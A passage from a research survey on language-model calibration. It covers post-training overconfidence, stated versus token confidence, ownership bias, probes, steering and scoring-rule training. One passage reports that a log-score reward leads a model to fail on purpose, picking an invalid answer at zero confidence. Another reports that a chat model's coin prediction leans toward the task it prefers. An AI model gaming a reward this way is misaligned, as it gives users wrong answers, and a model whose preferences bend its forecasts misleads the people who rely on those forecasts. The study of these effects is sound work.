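| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.769 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.647 | 0.917 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.777 | 0.992 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.879 | 0.9994 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.952 | 0.99996 | 0.86 |

The third column is badly calibrated, because answers that are right 70% of the time have a probability of 99%. But q always rises with p, so someone who knows β can invert the map and recover p exactly. Even a crude correction works well. Dividing a model's logits by a constant, called a temperature, divides the log-odds by the same constant, and the last column shows that a temperature of 5.5 brings most of the values back to within about a percentage point of p. With no penalty, every probability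 above 0.5 becomes 1, and nobody can recover p from the output.

When a question has three or more possible answers, post-training can change which questions the model is most confident about. Suppose one question has two answers at 50% each, and another has one answer at 45% and two at 27.5%. At β = 0.1, the 50% stays at 50%, while the 45% becomes 82%. The chat model is now more confident on the question where its answer is less likely to be right. The answers to each question keep their original ranking, and a researcher can still recover the original probabilities from the full set of new ones. But a researcher who looks only at the top probability will find that discrimination has fallen.

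### Rewards that don't track correctness

The derivation assumed that the reward is correctness. In training on human feedback, the reward comes from a model of what people prefer, and people can prefer responses for other reasons. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' summary, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found that reward models often favour responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct.

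Such a bias can reverse the order of the probabilities as well as stretch the scale. Suppose the answer that is right 40% of the time is worded more boldly than the one that is right 60% of the time, and that this earns it an extra 0.3 in reward. Its average reward is then 0.7, against 0.6 for the better answer. At β = 0.1, the probabilities become 36% for the better answer and 64% for the worse one. Anyone who knows the rewards can still recover the original probabilities, but no single temperature will restore them, and nothing in the chat model's output shows that the order has changed.

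*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao et al., 2025) attributes miscalibration to "preference collapse". Optimising for the preferred response leads a model to neglect alternatives that may also be correct, so its probability concentrates on one answer. The derivation shows that a weak penalty is enough to cause this move towards 100/0, even with unbiased raters and a perfect reward.

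Kalai and colleagues point to a related incentive in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". With a 10% chance, it scores 0.1 points on average. If training rewards responses in the same way, the formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose a base model is equally likely to say "I don't know" and to offer a guess that is right 30% of the time. Training with β = 0.1 raises the odds in favour of guessing to e³, about 20 to 1.

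"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 75%, the deduction is three points, so a guess has a higher expected score than abstaining only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. This changes when the assistant should answer, but it doesn't by itself restore calibrated token probabilities, because a model trained on this reward would still gain by putting all its probability on the best response.

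### Whether chat models lose the information

If post-training mostly rescales probabilities, those of chat models should still separate right answers from wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested this on 15 chat models, with over 640,000 prompts from five multiple-choice datasets. It used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Most of the models gave probabilities above 0.95 even on answers that were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated, with a correlation of −0.07 between accuracy and calibration error.

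Discrimination did improve with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81.

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUC of the chosen letter's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.693 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.597 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.602 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 |

SOLAR, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral are about equally accurate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities are far more informative than those of the other two. So a chat model's accuracy doesn't determine how informative its probabilities are, and some training recipes may destroy more of that information than others.

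Plaut and colleagues also used the signal to replace a model's answer with an abstention whenever the answer's probability fell below a threshold, which they chose using just 20 questions with known answers. A right answer earned one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer minus two, with totals scaled so that getting everything right scored 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 2.5 to 27.9 and Llama 3.1 8B from −11.5 to 18.0. GPT-4o, which already made few errors, rose only from 59.9 to 61.4.

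The study included no base models because many didn't answer in the required format. It therefore shows that chat models keep useful information, but not how much they lost during post-training.

In BaseCal, Tan and colleagues had a chat model answer a question, then fed the question and answer to its base model. They used the average probability that the base model gave to the answer's tokens as the confidence in the chat model's answer. A variant uses less compute by not running the full base model on new questions. Instead, a linear map trained beforehand converts the chat model's final hidden states into approximations of the base model's, and the base model's output layer computes the probabilities from these. Neither method needs labelled answers.

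The table gives results on TriviaQA, with the ECE first and the Brier score second. The third column shows a temperature fitted to labelled answers.

| Chat model | Its own probabilities | Its own, rescaled by a temperature | Base model's probabilities | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 / 0.209 | 0.023 / 0.170 | 0.031 / 0.172 | 0.039 / 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 / 0.312 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.112 / 0.179 | 0.139 / 0.192 |
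| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 / 0.247 | 0.029 / 0.194 | 0.027 / 0.195 | 0.031 / 0.197 |

The third and fourth columns matter most. When two sets of confidences have similarly low calibration error, a difference in Brier score mostly reflects discrimination, and here the Brier scores are almost the same. A chat model's probabilities are therefore about as informative on these questions as its base model's, once a single number has corrected their scale. The linear map supports this conclusion because it recovers most of the benefit from the chat model's hidden states alone.

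The results were different on MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's probabilities had an ECE of 0.038 and a Brier score of 0.147. The best Brier score from rescaling the chat model's own probabilities was 0.180, with an ECE of 0.047. Post-training may have erased some information about these questions. But the base model's probabilities could also help simply because they come from a second model. When two models disagree about an exam question, at least one is wrong, so a low base-model probability for the chat model's answer could be a useful warning even if post-training had erased nothing.

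Borrowing the base model's confidence also has limits. Tan and colleagues' first method gave an ECE 42.9% lower than the best alternatives that use no labels, averaged over five datasets and three chat models. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.453 to 0.246, which is still very poor. An average over tokens can stay high when most of the tokens are easy to predict and the one that matters is wrong, so it is not the probability that an answer is right.

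In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the network post-training changes calibration. They compared a base model with its chat model by applying the output layer to every layer's hidden states, which shows what the network would answer if it stopped there. When the two models gave the same final answer, their intermediate predictions were similar throughout, but the chat model ended up more confident. On questions where their answers differed, the predictions matched in the early layers and then diverged sharply at one intermediate layer.

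Rescaling fits the first pattern but not the second, where the chat model has reached a different answer and may be right where the base model was wrong. If it is right, giving it the base model's low confidence in that answer would make it underconfident. Luo and colleagues therefore match the base model's probabilities mainly where the two networks behave alike. Elsewhere they match a measure of how the network's support for its answer is spread across the layers after the split. They use both parts to choose a single temperature, without labels.

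| Chat model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE with a temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

For Gemma 3 27B, the method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.238 to 0.052 by adjusting a single temperature. A temperature can't change which answer a model ranks first, so this reduction is good evidence that the calibration error from post-training is, on average, largely a matter of scale. It doesn't show that every question's probabilities return to their values before post-training.

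There is also evidence against relying on the base model at all. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on five datasets of mathematics, science and trivia. For every model and on every dataset, the base model's confidence in the chat model's output was a worse signal than self-consistency, the agreement among the chat model's own sampled answers. Base models are calibrated on their own quick answers, and that calibration may be of little use for judging an answer that another network reached by reasoning. This result is reassuring about lost information, because it shows that a chat model's own samples can contain a better signal than its base model provides.

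### A coin that favours the assistant's preferences

Marks and colleagues tested whether post-training changes what a network predicts about other people's words, as well as the answers the assistant gives. They wrote a message in the human's turn in which the human would assign one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to work out how much poison to put in a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the human reported how the coin had landed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it.

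The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Anthropic had earlier found that the dice problem was among the tasks this model most prefers and the poison program among those it least prefers. To rule out a bias toward the word "heads", Marks and colleagues paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones, then made two versions of each pair with heads and tails swapped, for 50 versions in total. The chat model consistently gave more probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

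Rescaling cannot explain this, because the formula leaves two equally likely outcomes with the same reward at 50/50, however weak the penalty is. A temperature high enough to bring 88% and 1% close to 50/50 would also flatten the model's well-founded predictions. The assistant's preferences have affected the model's prediction of what a different speaker will say about a coin.

That doesn't establish that the network is steering events towards what it wants. Post-training teaches Claude to avoid harmful text, and the habit extends beyond the assistant's turns. When Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, with no chat format, it changed the subject every time. Such a network might avoid "tails" simply because the word makes a harmful continuation more likely. Under either explanation, a chat model's token probabilities are no longer just forecasts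 of text, and a researcher who treats them as neutral predictions about the world may be measuring the assistant's character instead.

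## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

If post-training distorts a chat model's token probabilities, the assistant's stated confidence might be a better indicator of whether its answer is correct. Published comparisons have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers have asked for confidence in different ways and about different answers.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number, such as a percentage. Another is to have the model choose from a set of verbal labels. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven, from "very low" to "very high", and scored them in equal steps from 0 to 1, so that "high" counted as 0.83. The researchers chose this spacing, and a model that consistently says "high" about answers that are right 70% of the time would look miscalibrated only because of that choice. The third method is P(True),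 the probability the model assigns to "True" when judging a proposed answer.

A written number carries less information than P(True) because it is a single pick from a distribution. Suppose a model would write "90%" six times in ten and "50%" the other four. A user will probably see 90%, although the average of the numbers the model might have written is 74%. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, had Qwen3-8B, an open model, solve problems and write a confidence after each answer. They then replaced the written number with the average of the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the AUC from 0.644 to 0.765 on mathematics and from 0.690 to 0.782 on programming, with no retraining.

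The probabilities behind the assistant's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did. But they were hardly better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics of 0.442, compared with 0.472 for the stated confidence.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested chat models of the time, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. The confidence the models stated when asked was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

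Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested six open models in three setups on MMLU, and percentages had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than P(True) in all 18 combinations. For Llama 3.1 70B in chat format, the ECE was 0.41 for percentages and 0.11 for P(True).

Tian and colleagues asked models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate all four options, three of which are wrong. Suppose a model assigns 90% to every answer it rates. Its ECE is 0.17 if it rates only its own answers and 73% of them are right, which was the average accuracy of these chat models, but 0.65 if it rates all four options. This difference explains why the 2026 errors are so large. It doesn't explain why percentages did worse than P(True), because both methods were used on the same options.

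Tian and colleagues also tested a form of P(True), and stated confidence was generally better calibrated than that as well, so the choice of comparison measure doesn't explain the difference in results either. But they estimated the probabilities by sampling, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read P(True) directly from the model's output scores. The two studies also used different models.

There is a similar difference in how the researchers obtained the stated number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed the probability of every percentage from 0 to 100 instead of letting the model write one freely. They corrected each probability for how likely the model was to produce that percentage with no question present, then took the percentage with the highest corrected score. The correction removes a bias towards short labels, but the result may not be the number a user would have read.

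*Same Answer, Different Confidence* comes closest to a direct check of the 2023 result. It used Tian and colleagues' prompt and their three datasets, plus a fourth, to test five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model rated its own answers. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, against about 0.31 for token probabilities. The earlier result therefore doesn't carry over to small open models in general, even when they rate their own answers. The results could differ because of the models, their lower accuracy or the way the researchers read the token probabilities.

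An answer's probability depends on the text before it, so the paper kept each answer fixed and changed that text.

| Confidence in the same answers | Average confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | | 0.433 | 0.702 |

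The two token scores have nearly the same ECE but err in opposite directions. After a bare question, the models were mostly underconfident, probably because chat models tend to reply in sentences and so give a short answer low probability as an opening. After the original prompt, they were overconfident on average in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The AUC column shows that the two scores also rank the answers differently, and that stated confidence ranks them better than one score and worse than the other.

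Most of this shift came from the instruction. Telling the model to give only a short answer, without mentioning confidence, was enough to turn stated confidence's advantage in ranking answers into a slight disadvantage. Context mattered much less when the models chose among lettered options. Changing it moved the AUC comparison by 0.043 on average and never changed which method ranked answers better.

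Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also show no clear advantage for either stated confidence or token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reports averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset, using the best of ten prompts for stated confidence. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.268. Token probabilities had an ECE of 0.197 when averaged over the whole response and 0.296 when averaged over the answer alone. All three measures had an AUC between 0.62 and 0.66. Agreement among 100 sampled answers did far better, with an ECE of 0.090 and an AUC of 0.836, but required 100 times as much generation.

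### Difficulty and newer commercial models

Stated confidence changes too little with difficulty. In the reasoning-model study, its expected calibration error was 0.135 on mathematics and 0.401 on trivia and science questions, and this error grew as accuracy fell. A model that is always highly confident looks well calibrated on a test where it is nearly always right.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models, most of them commercial, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, nearly all were underconfident. People show this "hard-easy effect" too. Any confidence that only partly follows difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low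 on easy ones, so the effect needs no special psychological explanation.

The prompts differed again, which may explain the contrast between this underconfidence and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results. Michael and colleagues had each model divide its confidence among all the options at once and rescaled the numbers if they didn't add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option separately, and the confidences for the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method.

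A question's difficulty is hard to separate from its subject matter, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty directly. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability that each guess is within that range. The best possible guesses would be within range 56.8% of the time.

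| Model | True success rate | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |

The models are almost equally accurate, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in calibration. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. But on the one-year range, the 11 models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%.

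LifeEval tests confidence that a model can calculate without assessing its own knowledge. Rough statistics on how long people live are enough to work out the chance that a guess falls within ten years. Good results therefore don't guarantee that the same model can detect when it has recalled a fact incorrectly. All eleven models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

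### The same answer in two speakers' turns

A chat model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who gave it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed a proposed answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn along with the question. They asked the model for its confidence in each of the three ways. The table shows averages across the six chat models on MMLU. The last row is for a forecaster who gives every option 25%.

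| Way of asking | Assistant's turn: ECE | Assistant's turn: Brier | User's turn: ECE | User's turn: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.547 | 0.429 | 0.352 |
| Verbal scale | 0.501 | 0.433 | 0.240 | 0.181 |
| 25% for every option | 0 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 |

Moving the answer to the assistant's turn raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 26 with the verbal scale. Average confidence rose by 16, 18 and 27 points respectively. The effect varied widely between models. With percentages, ECE rose by 34.7 points for Qwen3 30B but only 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B, an increase that was not statistically significant.

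Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the user's turn as an easy way to get better confidence estimates. This does help, but even then, only the verbal scale had a better average Brier score than a forecaster who knows nothing except that there are four options (last row of the table).

The effect also appeared on other tests, where the model judged a single answer without seeing a list of options. It raised the average ECE by 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the test and the way of asking. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed it too. On MMLU, its confidence was 8 points higher and its ECE 0.077 higher in the assistant's turn with P(True), 11 points and 0.087 higher with percentages, and 22 points and 0.113 higher with the verbal scale.

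Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model trusts its own process of generating answers. They contrast it with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. But the user's turn presented the answer as part of the question and didn't say that the user believed it, which weakens the contrast. The prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not account for the whole effect.

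Is the bias a trait of the assistant character or of the chat format? The two are hard to pull apart, because the turn labels are what tell the predictor which character gave the answer. At least three explanations fit the results:

- Text predictors may expect any speaker to stand by what they have just said. The effect would then appear with other characters, and in base models.
- Post-training may have taught this particular character to sound sure of itself.
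- The higher confidence may be a sensible inference that the experiment made wrong. In normal use, an answer in the assistant's turn is the one the model found most likely, and on these questions it is right about 73% of the time. An option inserted at random is right 25% of the time.

Researchers could help separate these possibilities by putting the answer in the turns of two invented speakers and giving the same transcripts to a base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two positions only in chat models.

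Some evidence suggests that authorship doesn't explain the whole difference in confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* gave models an answer without saying who wrote it. When a model had answered a question wrong, it was 4.4 points more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's. Since nothing marked the answer as its own, the model probably found it more plausible. This difference is much smaller than the 16 to 27 points above, which suggests that the speaker or the wording accounts for most of that larger difference, though the models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

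The same paper found that stated confidence depends only weakly on the answer itself. Models gave the correct answer 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number. They gave lower confidence to absurd answers, such as the answer to a different question, which averaged 18%.

The rise in P(True) matters most for comparing the predictor with the persona, because P(True) is a token probability and still changes by 16 points when the same answer is attributed to a different speaker. Measuring confidence from token probabilities instead of the model's statements therefore doesn't remove the persona's influence.

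### An accuracy signal that doesn't reach the words

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that overconfident models do have an internal signal of how likely they are to be right, but their stated confidence fails to reflect it. They studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

The researchers first asked a model to answer each question 50 times, without asking for its confidence, and recorded how often it was right. A linear probe then predicted that success rate from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the Qwen base model, the probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80. In a separate run, the researchers asked the model only how confident it was that it could answer, and a second probe predicted the number the model stated.

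Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes' directions, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of success and its stated confidence separately.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so near-zero similarity between the signals is not very striking. A follow-up analysis found ten directions for each signal, and the two sets were about as far apart as random ones. The network doesn't appear to base its stated confidence on the information that best predicts its success, but it doesn't seem to have a special mechanism that keeps the two signals apart.

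The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar took the difference between the average hidden states for high and low confidence and compared its direction with that of the same difference for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions became weakly aligned, reaching a similarity of 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to the reasoning corrupting the confidence. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, so the request for a solution must have caused the reversal before the model wrote any reasoning.

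To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model says, researchers added multiples of it to the hidden states during generation. On competition mathematics, this raised the average confidence stated by Llama 3.1 8B from 45% to 86% or lowered it to 18%, depending on the sign of the multiple. Directions from base models also changed stated confidence in the chat models made from them, so at least part of this mechanism survives post-training.

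Finally, they used the first probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question and pushed its stated confidence towards that estimate.

| Model, competition mathematics | ECE of answer's token probability | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

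(The first two columns are another case where stated confidence beats token probabilities, this time in small open models.)

The paper describes overconfidence as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The probe supports the second half of that claim, since the hidden states clearly contain information about how likely the model is to succeed. The steering experiment adds less. The probe learned from questions with known answers, and the researchers then made the model state the probe's estimate, but they could have made it state any other number in the same way. Showing that the network can use this information by itself requires an experiment in which training changes the stated confidence without supplying the model with estimates.

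### Training with a scoring rule

Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a reward that does, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

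reward = z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × (2c − c²) − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c²

which is highest when c = p. For an answer that is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
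| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

An honest model that is right with probability p scores p² on average, so finding better answers still raises its score. It averages 0.36 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.16 if it is right 40% of the time.

The logarithmic score lacks this property. It also rewards honesty, but its penalties have no upper limit, a difference that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies as critical. If it replaces the Brier penalty, an honest model scores p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is −0.07 at p = 0.6. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so it does better by failing on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

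*Beyond Binary Rewards* compared the logarithmic score with the Brier penalty on a toy task. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to choose an invalid option and state zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02.

RLCR's reward applies to the model's stated confidence, not to the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the model still earns more reward by putting all its probability on its best answer. Successful training could therefore produce an assistant whose stated confidence is better calibrated than the predictor's token probabilities.

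In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with the same reward, written differently. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned more than its average success rate. In a comparison across five datasets, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

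Guo and colleagues also examined what the training had changed. Before training, the model ended up favouring high confidence scores for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, its last layers shifted many of the wrong answers towards low scores. The output probabilities changed almost only at the digit that stated the confidence, and the overall arrangement of the hidden states barely changed. The researchers infer that a weak confidence signal already existed and that training improved its translation into words. This is better evidence for a readout failure than steering provides, because the trained model produces the score without intervention. It isn't conclusive, since a measure of overall similarity can miss a small but important change in the hidden states.

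Two studies from September 2026 found limits to this kind of training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and general questions (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*).

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUC | General: ECE | General: AUC | General: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
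| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 | 0.503 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| Calibrated examples, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |

RLCR more than halved the calibration error on mathematics, but much of the benefit disappeared on other subjects. The model was right 44% of the time on the general questions. If it had stated its average accuracy on each dataset as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been at most 0.246, better than RLCR's 0.311.

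Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence values that models state before this training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise what a model produces, and the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand responses, training does very little to make that answer more frequent, even when 30% would be accurate. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

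To fix this, they first train the model on examples. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence, which is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each target value, so that it has used the whole range of confidence before RLCR starts. From wrong responses it learns only the target confidence, not the reasoning.

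Fan and colleagues argue that the limit comes from having the model write its confidence as a number. In their experiments, models trained with RLCR still used only a handful of values and often gave right and wrong answers the same one. Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and trains their relative probability to match the chance that the answer is right. Training can adjust that probability directly, without the model first having to write a particular number. When they trained models on programming and tested them on mathematics, CREDO had an ECE of 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR. But the assistant never puts this probability into words, so a user can see it only if the software displays it.

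## Whether a model can report its own probabilities

Training with a scoring rule compares the assistant's stated confidence with the facts, not with the network's probabilities. An assistant could therefore learn to state accurate confidence levels without learning to report anything about the network that produces its words.

### Two tests of a stated confidence

Suppose a chat model answers 100 questions. On each question, 90% of its sampled answers agree, but the answer they agree on is right for only 60 questions. The assistant might state 90% confidence in every answer, matching how often its samples agree, or 60%, matching how often the agreed answer is right.

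| Stated confidence | Distance from the model's own answer share (90%) | Distance from its accuracy (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 30 points |
| 60% | 30 points | 0 |

Suppose a model gives the same answer 90% of the time when asked a question repeatedly, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. If the assistant states 90% confidence, it accurately describes its own behaviour but is overconfident about being right. Stating 60% would be calibrated, but it would be a bad forecast of what the model would say if asked again. One number can do both only if how often the model gives an answer matches how often such answers are right. Base models often meet that condition on short answers, and chat models often don't.

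*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes "faithful calibration", which is agreement with the model's own answers, from calibration against the facts. Testing faithful calibration takes only repeated sampling, but testing calibration against the facts also takes an answer key, because the model can't work out by itself whether its answers were right. For this reason, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) set calibration against the facts apart from the other self-descriptions they discuss in *Position*.

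Most tests of faithfulness compare how sure the assistant's wording sounds with its internal confidence. To estimate that confidence, researchers sample many answers and calculate the share consistent with the one the assistant gave. The score is one minus the average distance between the two, with every level of internal confidence weighted equally. An assistant that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one gets 1. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that without special instructions, models often didn't hedge, even when very uncertain. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the score by up to 0.2.

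### Describing every answer the model might give

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, wanted a model to summarise its whole answer distribution, not just give a number. For example, it might say that the main city of France is probably Paris but could be Toulouse or Marseille.

To score a summary, they took a fresh answer from the model, hid one word and had a second model guess it, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the summary carries the same information as the samples, the two sets of guesses match and the score is low. The table gives scores in thousandths, averaged over three sets of factual questions.

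| Model | Its single most likely answer | Asked to summarise all possible answers | Asked to reason about them first | Shown 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

When these models were asked to describe their uncertainty, they gave a worse description of it than their plain answer did. They could write a good summary when given the samples, so writing wasn't the difficulty. Models trained to reason did no better.

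The plain answer is hard to beat partly because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer in every sample for half the questions. When it reasoned about the possibilities first, it offered several answers on 36% of the questions even though its samples agreed on one. Yet on Natural Questions, 74.1% of the reasoned summaries contained the right answer, against 71.3% of the plain answers. Some of the extra possibilities were evidently true, although they misdescribed what the model would say. (A list of several answers also has more chances to include the right one.)

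### Why the control has to be another model

A model can report its own probabilities accurately and still may not have access to its internal state. Any capable model can predict that another one will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. A self-report is evidence of access only if it predicts the model's answers better than another model's prediction does.

A model's report of its own sampling temperature can be misleading. Sampling at a high temperature produces more erratic text, so a model can infer that the temperature was high by reading what it wrote. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report counts as introspective if it rests on the model's internal activity at the time. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025)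 argued for a stricter definition, which requires the process behind the report to be more reliable than any third-party process that uses no more computation. The models it tested were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, so they failed this standard.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a case where models did better. They trained a model to predict properties of its own replies without writing out any reasoning. One question gave a list of animals and asked what the second letter of the model's continuation would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had trained on.

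| Model whose replies are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

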